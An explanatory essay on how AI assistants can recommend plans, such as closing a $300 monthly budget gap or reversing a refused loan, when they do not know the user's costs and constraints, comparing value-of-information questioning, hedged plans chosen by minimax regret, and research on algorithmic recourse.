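# How AI assistants should propose plans when they do not know what users find costly

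## Recommending a plan without knowing what it costs the person

AI assistants such as ChatGPT often recommend plans that someone else has to carry out. Suppose a person writes that their monthly spending exceeds their income by $300 and asks how to close the gap. They could work evening shifts, move to a cheaper flat, refinance a loan at a variable rate, or make many small cuts. All four would close the gap, so which of them is a good plan depends on how hard each would be for this person. A request like this usually contains very little information about that.

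Such requests are common. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 US adults. In the previous three months, 48 percent had used an AI tool for financial advice or information, and 42 percent of those users had sought help with budgeting. The survey also asked people to write prompts to an AI adviser that knew nothing about them, and to include whatever would help it. They described their financial situation in 43 words on average. In those descriptions, only 34 percent gave a dollar amount, and 6 percent mentioned liquidity, meaning how much money they could access quickly. One 25-year-old listed a salary of about $75,000, rent of $1,700 a month and savings of about $80,000. These figures describe the person's resources, but an adviser would have to guess whether they would mind moving or could stand a second job.

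The same advice can be sound or bad depending on circumstances the assistant doesn't know. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate their safety on a seven-point scale. With no information about the user, the answers scored 5, or "safe". When the rating model also had the profile of a highly vulnerable user, with several problems at once such as low income, debt and chronic illness, the same answers scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the size of the drop depends on the rating prompt and the rating model. But the drop appeared for all three assistants and in both domains. For users in comfortable circumstances, the answers scored the same as they did without a profile, or higher.

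### Costs, constraints and regret

Here, a plan is a set or sequence of actions that an assistant recommends and the person carries out. Its cost includes effort and time as well as money, as it does in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). In one of the paper's examples, a loan applicant could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant may as well stay in the job and wait. If the applicant needs the loan now and can easily get a better-paid job, raising income looks easier.

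Risk is a fourth kind of cost. A variable-rate loan may take up no evenings and require little effort, but still weigh on somebody who worries about next year's rate. Willingness to take a risk also differs from the capacity to bear it. Someone with no savings may be happy to gamble but unable to absorb a loss. AI models do not always distinguish the two. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 synthetic client profiles and asked for investment portfolios, then fitted simpler statistical models to find which client details drove the results. For most of the four, stated risk tolerance carried 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight and income carried very little. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, drew on the details more evenly.

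A cost profile describes how burdensome one person finds each possible action, counting effort, time, money and risk together. C(p, u) is the cost of plan p to a person with profile u. In the simplest version, it is the sum of the costs of the plan's actions. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions* (Yadav, Hase and Bansal, 2021) scores each change from 0, for no burden, to 1, for the hardest change that is still possible. A change the person cannot make has infinite cost.

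That infinite entry marks a hard constraint, meaning an action the person cannot or will not take, rather than one that is merely costly. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) treats hard constraints and costs separately. One person might easily raise their income, but by no more than 10 percent, and might raise their savings by 50 percent only with great difficulty. Another person cannot raise their income at all. An assistant can trade one burden against another for the first person, but it has to leave income out of the second person's plan, because making the rest of the plan easier cannot offset an infinite cost.

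Adding up the costs of individual actions is a simplification, since an early step can change the cost of a later one. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) points out that another degree can make a better-paid job much easier to get. An early step can also make a later one harder. In a small numerical example from the paper, two actions cost 1 and 1.5 when taken alone but 3.5 in total when taken in sequence. The order of the steps can therefore matter as much as the choice of steps.

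The assistant does not observe u. What it can have is a prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible cost profiles before it learns anything from this person. With a prior P(u) it can work out the expected cost of a plan, which is the cost under each profile weighted by how probable that profile is:

expected cost of p = Σ P(u) × C(p, u), summed over all profiles u.

To judge a recommendation after the fact, one needs a different quantity. Regret is how much more a plan costs a person than the best available plan would have cost them:

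regret of p for u = C(p, u) − C(p*, u), where p* is the cheapest plan for somebody with profile u.

De Toni and colleagues define the aim of personalised recourse as minimising this number. The subtraction distinguishes a bad recommendation from a bad situation. If every route to the goal is painful for somebody, the least painful one still has a regret of zero.

### The refused loan

Algorithmic recourse is research on recommending actions that would reverse an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refused loan. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) first formalised the problem in machine learning, in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. Research on preference elicitation, which is learning what someone wants by asking questions or observing choices, had already dealt with unknown preferences for years. In the paper, a lender's model scores an applicant on features such as income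 and debt and refuses the loan, and the applicant wants to know what to change. In one hypothetical case, any of three changes would get the loan approved: going from five credit cards to three, reducing debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

Let x describe the applicant, a a change to those features, f the lender's model and A(x) the changes that are possible from x. The task is then to

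minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

The first condition is that the model approves the loan. The second rules out changes such as growing younger or giving up a doctorate. Anything else that makes one plan better than another has to come from the cost function, which somebody has to supply. Ustun and colleagues measured a change by how many percentiles it moves the applicant up or down the population's ranking. By default, a percentile counted the same for every feature, although an expert could adjust the weights.

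Other methods measured cost as the plain numerical distance between the applicant's current features and the required ones. This assumes that a larger change always costs more, an assumption that *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) states explicitly and rejects for most real cases. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, gives a counterexample in which two applicants are each advised to increase their monthly salary by $700. One earns $8,000 a month and the other $1,200, so the distance is the same for both, but the first needs a raise of about 9 percent and the second a raise of about 58 percent. Percentiles help with this, but like distance, they treat moving up as exactly as costly as moving back down.

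The scales can also depend on the lender's data. In a hypothetical example from Barocas and colleagues, an extra year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders could give the same applicant different advice, and neither would consider how the applicant weighs an extra year in the job against more income.

All of these measures assign the same cost to any two people whose files look alike. Yadav and colleagues found this assumption throughout earlier work that optimised for cost, including work that estimated costs from comparisons between features. According to Beretta, most approaches still make it, at least implicitly.

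De Toni and colleagues illustrate the problem with an applicant who has recently developed a disabling illness and has high medical bills. The lender's file shows high monthly expenses, so a recourse method recommends spending less. That may be good advice for the average customer, who has something to cut, but this applicant might have to go without treatment to follow it. The file doesn't mention the illness, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. In the notation above, the method minimised a single C(p) for everyone when it needed C(p, u).

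Such files leave out more than illness. Beretta lists nearby jobs, access to transport, caring duties at home and property that could be sold. The errors may also fall unevenly. Budde and colleagues quote Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's worry that disadvantaged people probably need recourse most often and have the least time, energy and money to carry it out.

The shared-cost assumption is useful for comparing how a lending model treats whole groups, which requires a common measure. Ustun and colleagues built theirs partly for such audits. They trained one credit model without any applicants under 35 and another on applicants of all ages. To be approved by the first model, the median young adult had to change at least one feature by 66 percentiles or more, compared with 14 under the second. That gap shows that something is wrong, even without a survey of individual hardship. But Budde and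 colleagues found that, even in audits, leaving out individual constraints can hide disparities between groups. This defence of the assumption also doesn't apply to advice, which is meant to help one person.

Records are a poor way for the adviser to find out more. People apply for a large loan only a handful of times in their lives, as De Toni and colleagues note, so a lender has no history of past choices to learn from, whereas a film service can learn from past viewing. A lender could instead gather data on the applicant's health, family and social media, but Barocas and colleagues call that a privacy disaster that would also undermine the autonomy the advice is supposed to serve. An AI assistant, unlike a lender's form, can hold a conversation, but when the user first asks for a plan, it is in much the same position as the form.

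### A running example

Suppose the assistant has found four plans that would each close the $300 monthly gap in the earlier example. It considers three profiles possible for the person: short of time (probability 0.4), attached to their home (0.4) or averse to risk (0.2). The burden scores below are invented. They put effort, time, money and risk on one scale, and a higher score means a heavier burden.

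| Plan | Short of time (0.4) | Attached to home (0.4) | Averse to risk (0.2) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: evening shifts | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4.4 |
| B: a cheaper flat | 1 | 9 | 4 | 4.8 |
| C: refinancing at a variable rate | 4 | 4 | 10 | 5.2 |
| D: many small cuts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Someone short of time, perhaps with children to collect after work, finds evening shifts almost unbearable but wouldn't much mind moving. Someone attached to their home would happily take the shifts but dreads moving. A risk-averse person can tolerate either but would struggle with a loan whose rate may rise. Small cuts are a moderate nuisance to everyone. The last column weights each cost by the probability that the user is that type of person, so for plan A it is 0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4.

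The plans' expected costs range only from 4.4 to 5.2, while the costs to actual people range from 1 to 10. Plan A has the lowest expected cost, but it is the worst of the four for anyone short of time. Their cost is 9 under plan A and would have been 1 with the cheaper flat, so their regret is 9 − 1 = 8. For the other two profiles, plan A is the best plan and the regret is zero.

In real cases, people mix these profiles and the assistant has no reliable prior. The table also leaves out hard constraints. If evening work were impossible for some of the people who are short of time, their 9 would become infinite, and so would the expected cost of plan A, however few they were. An assistant that works with averages therefore has to handle impossible actions separately.

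There are four main positions on what the assistant should do with a table like this. The first is that it should ask first whenever the value of information, meaning how much the answer is expected to improve the final plan, is greater than the burden of answering. The second is that it should propose a single hedged plan without asking, one that is tolerable under many cost profiles. It might select this plan by minimax regret, which means choosing the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. The third is that it should offer several different plans and let the person choose. It would select a set with a low expected minimum cost, which is the cost of the least costly plan in the set, averaged over plausible profiles. The fourth is that it should learn from choice queries, which ask the person to pick the plan they prefer from a small set, and use each pick to improve the next proposal.

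## The case for asking first

The strongest argument for asking first is that some missing facts decide whether a plan works at all, and the person can often supply them in a few words. Suppose someone asks how to close a $300 monthly budget gap. The assistant can't tell from the request whether they could work in the evenings. If they look after a parent every night, evening shifts are no use to them, even if such shifts suit most people with the same income and rent.

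The case for asking first is clearest when users have hard constraints. A plan that requires moving is useless to somebody who cannot move, whereas misjudging how much they dislike moving only makes the plan worse than it could have been. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice from language models, instructs its graders to distinguish constraints from preferences. An answer gets the lowest mark if it tells a person with no savings to set money aside each month without addressing how they could.

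Planning software produces this sort of advice easily. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023), a paper on algorithmic recourse, calls a recommendation that breaks a constraint a "loophole". Some search methods return loopholes because they cannot enforce rules such as the fact that two more years of account history also make the applicant two years older. That rule holds for everybody, so a programmer can build it in without asking anyone. But universal rules are only some of the constraints on a particular person. The paper therefore argues that an audit based on them can show that a lending model harms people but not that it is safe. Likewise, an assistant can use common knowledge to discard impossible plans, but not to establish that a particular person can carry out the ones that remain.

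The assistant could also propose a plan and learn about the constraints when the person objects. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this in 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. A simulated user disclosed a constraint only after the model proposed something that violated it. There might be no iron in the house, or the user might worry about tools that get very hot. GPT-5, the best of ten models, ended with a workable plan that met every constraint in 67.75 percent of tasks. The models also kept breaking constraints that the user had already disclosed. For the user's preferences, this happened about once every two tasks. Preferences were harder to satisfy than limits of the environment, perhaps because one preference can rule out many tools at once.

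These results are evidence against relying on trial and error, but they don't show that asking questions would have solved the problem. When Liu and colleagues repeated all the disclosed constraints to the model at every turn, accuracy rose by less than 3 percent for three of the four models they tried, so stating the constraints was not enough to make the models good at planning around them. The tasks also averaged about 20 constraints of each kind, probably far more than apply to a household budget.

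### What a question is worth

Answering questions takes users time and patience, so the assistant also needs a way to decide when to stop asking. Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to calculate the value of information, and the assistant can compare that value with the burden of answering.

The calculation starts with the best the assistant can do now, which is the lowest expected cost of any plan:

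V(now) = min over p of Σ P(u) × C(p, u).

In the running example, this is 4.4, the expected cost of evening shifts. Now take a question q and one possible answer, a. The answer changes the probability of each profile from P(u) to P(u | a), the probability of profile u given answer a. The assistant then picks the best plan again:

V(a) = min over p of Σ P(u | a) × C(p, u).

The assistant does not know in advance which answer it will get, so it weights each result by the probability of that answer:

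V(after q) = Σ P(a) × V(a), summed over all answers a.

The value of information is the difference:

VoI(q) = V(now) − V(after q).

The question q is worth asking when VoI(q) is greater than k, where k is the burden on the person of answering it, measured on the same scale as the burdens of the plans.

Suppose the assistant asks whether the person is short of time. With probability 0.4 they say yes, and the cheaper flat then costs them 1. With probability 0.6 they say no, which leaves a 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3 chance that they are attached to home and a 1/3 chance that they are averse to risk. Evening shifts are then the best plan, with an expected cost of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.33. The expected cost over both answers is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.33 = 1.2. Asking lowers the expected cost from 4.4 to 1.2, so the question is worth 3.2.

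A question about risk is worth much less. With probability 0.2 the person is averse to risk, and the best plan is evening shifts, which the assistant would have proposed anyway, at a cost of 2. With probability 0.8 the person is not averse to risk, and the best plan becomes refinancing, at a cost of 4. The average cost is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6, so the question is worth 0.8. If each question costs the person 1 unit, the values are as follows.

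| Question | Best plan if yes | Best plan if no | Expected cost after asking | Value | Value minus burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you short of time? | B, cost 1 | A, cost 1.33 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Are you attached to your home? | A, cost 1 | B, cost 2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Are you averse to risk? | A, cost 2 | C, cost 4 | 3.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The assistant should ask only about time. Once the person has answered, asking about the home adds nothing, although that question looks worthwhile in the table. If the person is short of time, the assistant already knows their profile. If they aren't, evening shifts are the best plan for both remaining profiles.

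Hard constraints raise the value of asking. If evening work is impossible for even a few of the people who are short of time, plan A is ruled out, and the best plan without asking is the cheaper flat, at 4.8. If moving is also impossible for a few of the people attached to their home, that plan is ruled out too, which leaves small cuts at 5.0. The time question still brings the expected cost down to 1.2, so its value rises from 3.2 to 3.6 and then to 3.8. Suppose a few people also have nothing left to cut and a few others cannot get a new loan. Then no plan has a finite expected cost, and an assistant that goes by expected cost cannot choose without asking. In practice, an impossible plan has a finite cost, which is the harm done when it fails, perhaps some more months of growing debt. A very rare constraint may therefore not be worth asking about, but a common one usually is.

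Before the burden comes off, a question can never have a negative value. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove this for any fixed set of actions. In terms of costs, their result is

Σ P(a) × min over p of E[C(p) | a] ≤ min over p of E[C(p)],

where E[C(p)] is the expected cost of plan p and E[C(p) | a] is its expected cost given answer a. The assistant could always ignore the answer and keep its original plan, so an answer it uses well cannot leave it worse off on average. The two sides are equal when one plan is best whatever the person answers. The proof assumes that the assistant's probabilities are right, which matters a good deal in practice.

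### Why certainty is the wrong target

Many systems instead ask whatever question most reduces their uncertainty about the user, which researchers call maximising information gain. In the running example, this rule leads to an unnecessary question if the person first answers that they are not short of time. The system would then ask about their home, which would remove all remaining doubt about their profile, but they would get evening shifts whatever they answered.

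*Active Collaborative Filtering* (Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, 2003) found the same problem with film recommendations. Its system could ask a viewer to rate one more film before it recommended another. Choosing that film by value of information improved the recommendations significantly more than choosing at random. Choosing the film whose ratings varied most across viewers, a standard measure of uncertainty, gave almost the same improvement as choosing at random. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared value of information with information gain on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version gave nearly as many correct answers as the value-of-information version but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

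Information gain can still be a useful guide when finding out what someone wants is most of the task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions that made the customer's true goal more predictable in simulated shopping and airline services. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, with about 1.2 questions per task. The study also shows that a weak planner limits how much asking can help. One agent solved 15.4 percent of tasks when the request was vague and only 18 percent when it had the full request from the start, so even perfect questions could not have helped it much.

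### Having a language model make the estimates

The formula needs probabilities, predicted answers and payoffs, but a real assistant has none of these ready. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate them during a conversation, with no extra training.

The model first assigns a probability to each possibility about the user, such as each disease a patient might have. Then, for each question on a short list, it predicts how the user would answer under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities gives the chance of each answer. The program adds each imagined answer to the conversation separately, and the model estimates the probabilities again. The program uses the new probabilities to find the best action after each answer and its expected utility. It averages these utilities, weighted by the chance of each answer, then subtracts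 the expected utility of acting now and a fixed penalty for asking. If the result for the best question is positive, the program asks it and repeats the process with the real answer. Otherwise, it acts without asking another question.

Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals the user had in mind, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess
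- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, with a payoff of 10
- predicting which of three flights a traveller would prefer, after seeing five of their earlier choices
- buying a product online after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the request

The researchers compared the value-of-information method with four alternatives. One never asked, one asked a fixed number of questions, one let the model ask when it was unsure, and one kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. For the fixed number and the threshold, they tried a range of settings and used the best setting of each for the comparison. Value of information still matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the flight task, which is the closest of the four tasks to learning a cost profile, GPT-4.1 earned the same reward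 with about 1.5 questions as with a fixed four.

The value-of-information method also adjusted to the stakes. In one medical case, the confidence rule would have stopped the questions after the ninth, when the model was 90 percent confident in a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information method led the model to keep asking until the thirteenth. In an animal game with the same penalty per question, the confidence rule would have continued to the seventeenth question, long after further questions had stopped being worth the penalty.

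The method failed when the cost per question was high. On the animal and medical tasks together, Gemini 2.5 Flash with value of information beat the best alternative by 0.34 to 1.36 points when each question cost between 0.01 and 0.05. At a cost of 0.10, it fell 0.90 points behind. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. With correct probabilities, this should not happen on average, because the method would stop asking once a question's expected benefit no longer exceeded its cost. Most likely, the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. An assistant that makes this error would ask too many questions when the user is busy and least wants to be interrupted.

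Their version has other limits. The program asks only closed questions, such as yes-or-no or multiple-choice ones, so that it can list every possible answer. It chooses from a fixed list of actions, but a person's answer to a budgeting question may suggest a plan that nobody had listed. It also treats every question as equally burdensome, though a question about debt or illness may be much more unwelcome than one about free evenings.

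It also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together, a weakness that Boutilier and colleagues had already pointed out. Suppose the person has a fifth way to close the gap, letting out a spare room. This costs them 1 if the lease allows a lodger and they can bear to live with one, and 12 otherwise. Each condition holds with probability one half. Even if the assistant learns that one condition holds, the expected cost of a lodger is 6.5, worse than evening shifts at 4.4. Each question alone therefore has zero value, and the assistant asks neither. But one time in four both answers are yes and the person saves 3.4, so asking both is worth 0.85 on average, which could easily exceed the burden of two quick questions.

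Nguyen-Hien and colleagues removed the first of these limits. In their method, the model writes several guesses about what the user wants in ordinary language, and it can ask open questions. The penalty for asking depends on how many words the user has to read and write. They tested the method on cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Its plans satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than a baseline that always asked, though the two methods also use the answers differently. The users were simulated, and the method still looks only one step ahead.

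### Sorting, ranking and scoring

An assistant can ask everyone the same short set of questions before it plans anything, instead of working out each question as it goes. Budde and colleagues propose three versions for refused loan applicants, each more detailed than the last. In the simplest, applicants look at features that people can in principle change, such as income and savings, and say which ones they themselves can change. In the next, they also rank the changeable features by difficulty. In the most detailed, they give each feature a difficulty score and mark the ones that are impossible to change.

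The impossible features drop out of the search. For the rest, the program turns each rank or score s, where 1 is easiest, into a weight w that multiplies the cost of changing that feature. Their formula amounts to

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × ((s − 1) / (s_max − 1))^α.

With four ranks and weights from 1 to 7, setting α to 1 gives evenly spaced weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Setting it to 2 gives 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7, which puts most of the penalty on the hardest feature. The applicant has said only which changes are harder, not by how much. The designer sets those differences by choosing α, so the weights are still partly a guess about how hard this applicant finds each change.

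Budde and colleagues sampled answers at random instead of surveying real applicants, then checked what happened to the plans. Their main dataset, modelled on German credit records, has four features that people can in principle change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They generated plans with an exhaustive search and with a neural network. The search used the exact effects of the features on each other, for instance that higher income raises savings. It accepted only plans that led to a realistic profile, meaning one at least as likely in the data as the applicant's current one. The neural network favoured realistic profiles but did not require them.

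| Features each applicant can change | Search: plan leads to approval | Network: plan leads to approval | Network: resulting profile is realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The exhaustive search found no plan for nearly half of the applicants who could change two features, and for more than three quarters of those who could change only one. The network seems to do better, but increasingly by recommending profiles that hardly occur in the data. Part of the drop depends on the requirement that plans be realistic. When Budde and colleagues removed it from the search, more applicants got a plan, but the share still fell as constraints increased. The average cost of the successful plans rose only slightly, but that average leaves out everyone who no longer had a plan.

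Ranking alone caused much less trouble. When applicants ranked all four features and ruled none out, the exhaustive search still found a plan for 95.9 percent of them. But between 39 and 49 percent of applicants got a plan that required changing their lowest-ranked feature. Such a plan may be the best available if the feature is merely unpleasant to change, but it is worthless if the feature is impossible to change, and an assistant cannot tell from a ranking which is true. The most important of the three questions for an assistant to ask is therefore the simplest one, which is whether the user can change a feature at all.

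Budde and colleagues then examined what happens when constraints differ between groups. They assigned each person in the loan data a race at random, with no effect on income or any other feature. Each person could change only two features, which were more likely to be income and savings under a "privileged" profile, and loan amount and duration under the other. They assigned the privileged profile in three ways: at random, to the top 25 percent of earners, or to 90 percent of white and 5 percent of non-white applicants.

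Women already faced harder and less realistic plans than men before any personal constraints were added. The gap grew even when the profiles were random, and it grew more when the profiles depended on income, which is correlated with gender in this dataset. When the profiles depended on race, gaps also appeared between racial groups, although race affected nothing else in the data. Non-white women had the worst results. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would have missed the racial gaps.

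### When the answers leave no plan

One could read these findings as a reason not to ask. A lender that never learns about personal constraints can give nearly everyone a plan, while one that asks will have to tell many people that it has no plan for them.

But the constraints exist whether or not anyone asks about them. If 100 refused applicants can each change only two features, a search that ignores this limit finds a plan for about 96 of them, and a search that respects it finds one for about 54. The 42 who no longer get a plan lose nothing by answering, since any plan they got would have relied on a change they cannot make. Without the question, they would have discovered this after weeks or months of trying. Some of the 54 would also have received an unusable plan, although a usable one existed. Budde and colleagues likewise describe the disparities between groups as revealed, not caused,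 by personal constraints. This seems right, although the researchers invented the profiles. The case study therefore shows that such gaps can stay hidden, but not how large they are among real borrowers.

Reliably finding that no plan exists is also useful. Kothari and colleagues describe an invented lending model that refuses everyone who has applied before and is at least 60 years old. Nobody can undo either fact, so 42 of the 150 people in the example have no route to approval. Their method detects such cases by listing every profile a person could reach and checking whether the model would approve any of them. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) extends the check from single applicants to whole regions of the data. With a result like this, a regulator can object to the model and an applicant can look for another lender. Budde and colleagues suggest that governments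 or other third parties could take on part of the burden for people with no plan, although that would give applicants a reason to exaggerate their constraints.

The more serious worry is that people may overstate their limits without meaning to. Someone who says they cannot raise their income may mean that they could only do so by taking a job they would hate. The program then discards a plan they might have accepted had they seen the alternatives. Budde and colleagues warn that applicants who misunderstand the questions could rule out too much. *U-Define* (2026), a paper on tools for planning with language models, similarly argues that treating everything as a hard constraint is often too rigid. The loan simulations cannot show how often this happens, because every answer in them was true by design, and how well people can report their own costs is disputed. Still, if no plan fits the stated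 limits, the assistant can ask which limits the person would relax, and in exchange for what. By the formula above, this question is very valuable, since the alternative is no plan at all.

### Which costs are worth asking about

A question is worth asking only if different answers would lead to different plans. The assistant should therefore favour questions about hard constraints, especially those that would rule out the plan it is about to propose, and about facts on which people with similar requests differ widely, since it can guess the rest. Fine distinctions of degree are seldom worth asking about. In the running example, no choice depends on whether evening shifts would cost a busy person 8 or 9.

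An assistant can often ask about several constraints in one question. It could list working evenings, moving, taking out a new loan and cutting spending further, and ask which of these the person could not do. The combined answer is at least as useful as an answer about any one item, and ticking a list takes little longer than saying yes or no. The person can also keep their reasons private. Dong and colleagues caution that clarifying questions can draw out sensitive information such as medical symptoms. With a list, the applicant with high medical bills could say that they cannot spend less without mentioning an illness.

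The timing of a question can matter as much as its content. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed details from instructions to software agents and supplied them later, at set points in the work. On tasks that used online tools, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts in 78 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent for agents that learned it halfway through and 40 percent for those that never did. In code repair, the success rate was 81 percent when agents learned a missing constraint early, 68 percent when they learned it near the end, and 56 percent when they never did. These agents did the work themselves, so the figures do not carry over directly to plans that people carry out. But Gulati and colleagues suggest that timing matters because finished steps are hard to undo, and that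 applies at least as strongly to someone who has already given notice on a flat.

An assistant has less reason to ask first when mistakes are easy to correct. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a version of their factual task in which users could correct a wrong answer. With their method, the model then asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The smallest model they tested was about as accurate as before. A household plan is just as easy to correct while the person is still reading it. They can reply that evenings are impossible, and the assistant can try again. This works for constraints the person notices while reading, but they may notice others only after they have started to carry out the plan.

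## The case for proposing one plan without asking

People often leave details out of a request because stating them isn't worth the time. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) illustrates this with email. Somebody could write an email themselves and get every sentence exactly as they want it, but they will accept a slightly worse one from an assistant because it takes almost no effort. They could also keep requesting changes until it was perfect, but they stop once the remaining flaws bother them less than the work of fixing them would. An assistant that asks for all the missing details hands back the work the person was trying to avoid.

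A proposed plan is useful immediately, and the user's reply to it can reveal what a question would have. In the running example, suppose the assistant proposes evening shifts straight away. This is the best plan for 60 percent of users, at an average cost of 1.33. The other 40 percent are short of time. Suppose they reply that evenings won't work, at a cost of 1 unit, and the assistant then suggests the cheaper flat, which adds another 1. The expected total is 0.6 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. Asking everyone about their time first brings the total to 2.2, made up of 1.2 for the plan and 1 for the answer. Proposing first has the lower expected cost because only users who object have to reply.

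The advantage disappears if too few people object. Suppose a share s of the people short of time say so when they see the plan, and the rest struggle through the shifts at a cost of 9. The expected total is then 4.4 − 2.8s, which is below 2.2 only if s is above about 79 percent. The case for guessing is therefore strongest when a plan's drawbacks are obvious on reading.

Corrections can also improve later proposals. Beretta points out that most recourse systems fix their cost function before anyone uses them, so they learn nothing from how people respond. In one of the paper's examples, users' behaviour shows that the system had rated education as too easy and changing jobs as too hard. A system that learned from this could adjust both weights.

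### Lowest average cost or smallest possible regret

An assistant that proposes a single plan needs a rule for choosing it. The table below shows each plan's regret in the running example, which is how much worse it is for a person than the best plan for that person.

| Plan | Regret if short of time (0.4) | Regret if attached to home (0.4) | Regret if averse to risk (0.2) | Expected cost | Largest regret |
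|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: evening shifts | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 8 |
| B: a cheaper flat | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4.8 | 8 |
| C: refinancing at a variable rate | 3 | 3 | 8 | 5.2 | 8 |
| D: many small cuts | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5.0 | 4 |

An assistant proposes evening shifts if it minimises expected cost, and small cuts if it follows minimax regret. The expected cost of small cuts is 0.6 higher, but their largest regret is half that of evening shifts.

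This disagreement would arise whatever the probabilities were, because small cuts never have the lowest expected cost. If r is the probability that the person is averse to risk, the expected costs of shifts and the flat have an average of 5 − 2r, so at least one of them is below 5 whenever r is above zero. If r is zero, refinancing costs 4. An assistant that chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost would therefore never propose the small cuts, even though they are the only plan that nobody finds terrible.

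Minimising expected cost makes sense when the assistant has good reason to trust its probabilities and the person can easily reject a bad guess. It also produces the lowest total burden across many users. But a small change in the probabilities can change the choice. If the chance that the person is short of time were 0.43 instead of 0.40, and the chance that they are attached to home were 0.03 lower, the cheaper flat would have the lowest expected cost. Few assistants could estimate such a probability to within three percentage points.

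Minimax regret uses no probabilities, so this error cannot affect it. But the assistant still has to decide which profiles are possible, and one very unlikely profile can determine the choice. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) recommends the rule for safety-critical uses such as medicine, where regulators have to examine a policy before anyone follows it. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of how economists choose policies, treats the largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. On that reading, an assistant that proposes small cuts would never owe anyone more than 4.

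Minimax regret is also the better rule when steps are hard to undo, such as giving notice on a flat. But a hedged plan makes a poor first draft when correction is easy. Because small cuts are bearable, a person who would much rather have moved might never say so. Proposing evening shifts is more likely to prompt a reply that leads to a better plan. The assistant should propose its best guess if it expects to hear about a mistake in time, and hedge otherwise.

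### What minimax regret guarantees

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in the 1950s, though without endorsing it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies it to sequences of decisions. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action changes the situation, partly by chance, and brings some reward or cost. The planner in the paper is given the effects of each action but only rough upper and lower bounds on how much the user values that action. People find it very hard to put exact numbers on the strength of their preferences, so the aim is to plan well without those numbers.

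Starting from the regret of plan p for a person with profile u, they define the rule in two further steps:

largest regret(p) = max over u of regret(p, u)

minimax regret = min over p of largest regret(p).

Suppose the planner chooses a plan, and an opponent then chooses the possible cost profile under which that plan does worst against the best alternative. The gap between the two plans is the chosen plan's largest regret, δ, so no other plan can beat it by more than δ under any possible profile. For small cuts, δ is 4.

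Much of the earlier work on robust planning minimised the worst possible cost instead of the largest regret. Both rules select small cuts in the running example, but they can select different plans when some people find every plan hard. Suppose a fourth profile is somebody seriously ill, for whom moving costs 9 and every other plan costs 10. The worst possible cost is now 9 for moving and 10 for every other plan, so an assistant that minimises it proposes moving, even to people who dread leaving their home. Minimising the largest regret still selects small cuts, whose largest regret remains 4, because they cost the ill person only 1 point more than moving would. Regan and Boutilier make the same argument in general terms: minimax regret counts a bad outcome against a plan only if another plan would have done better for the same person.

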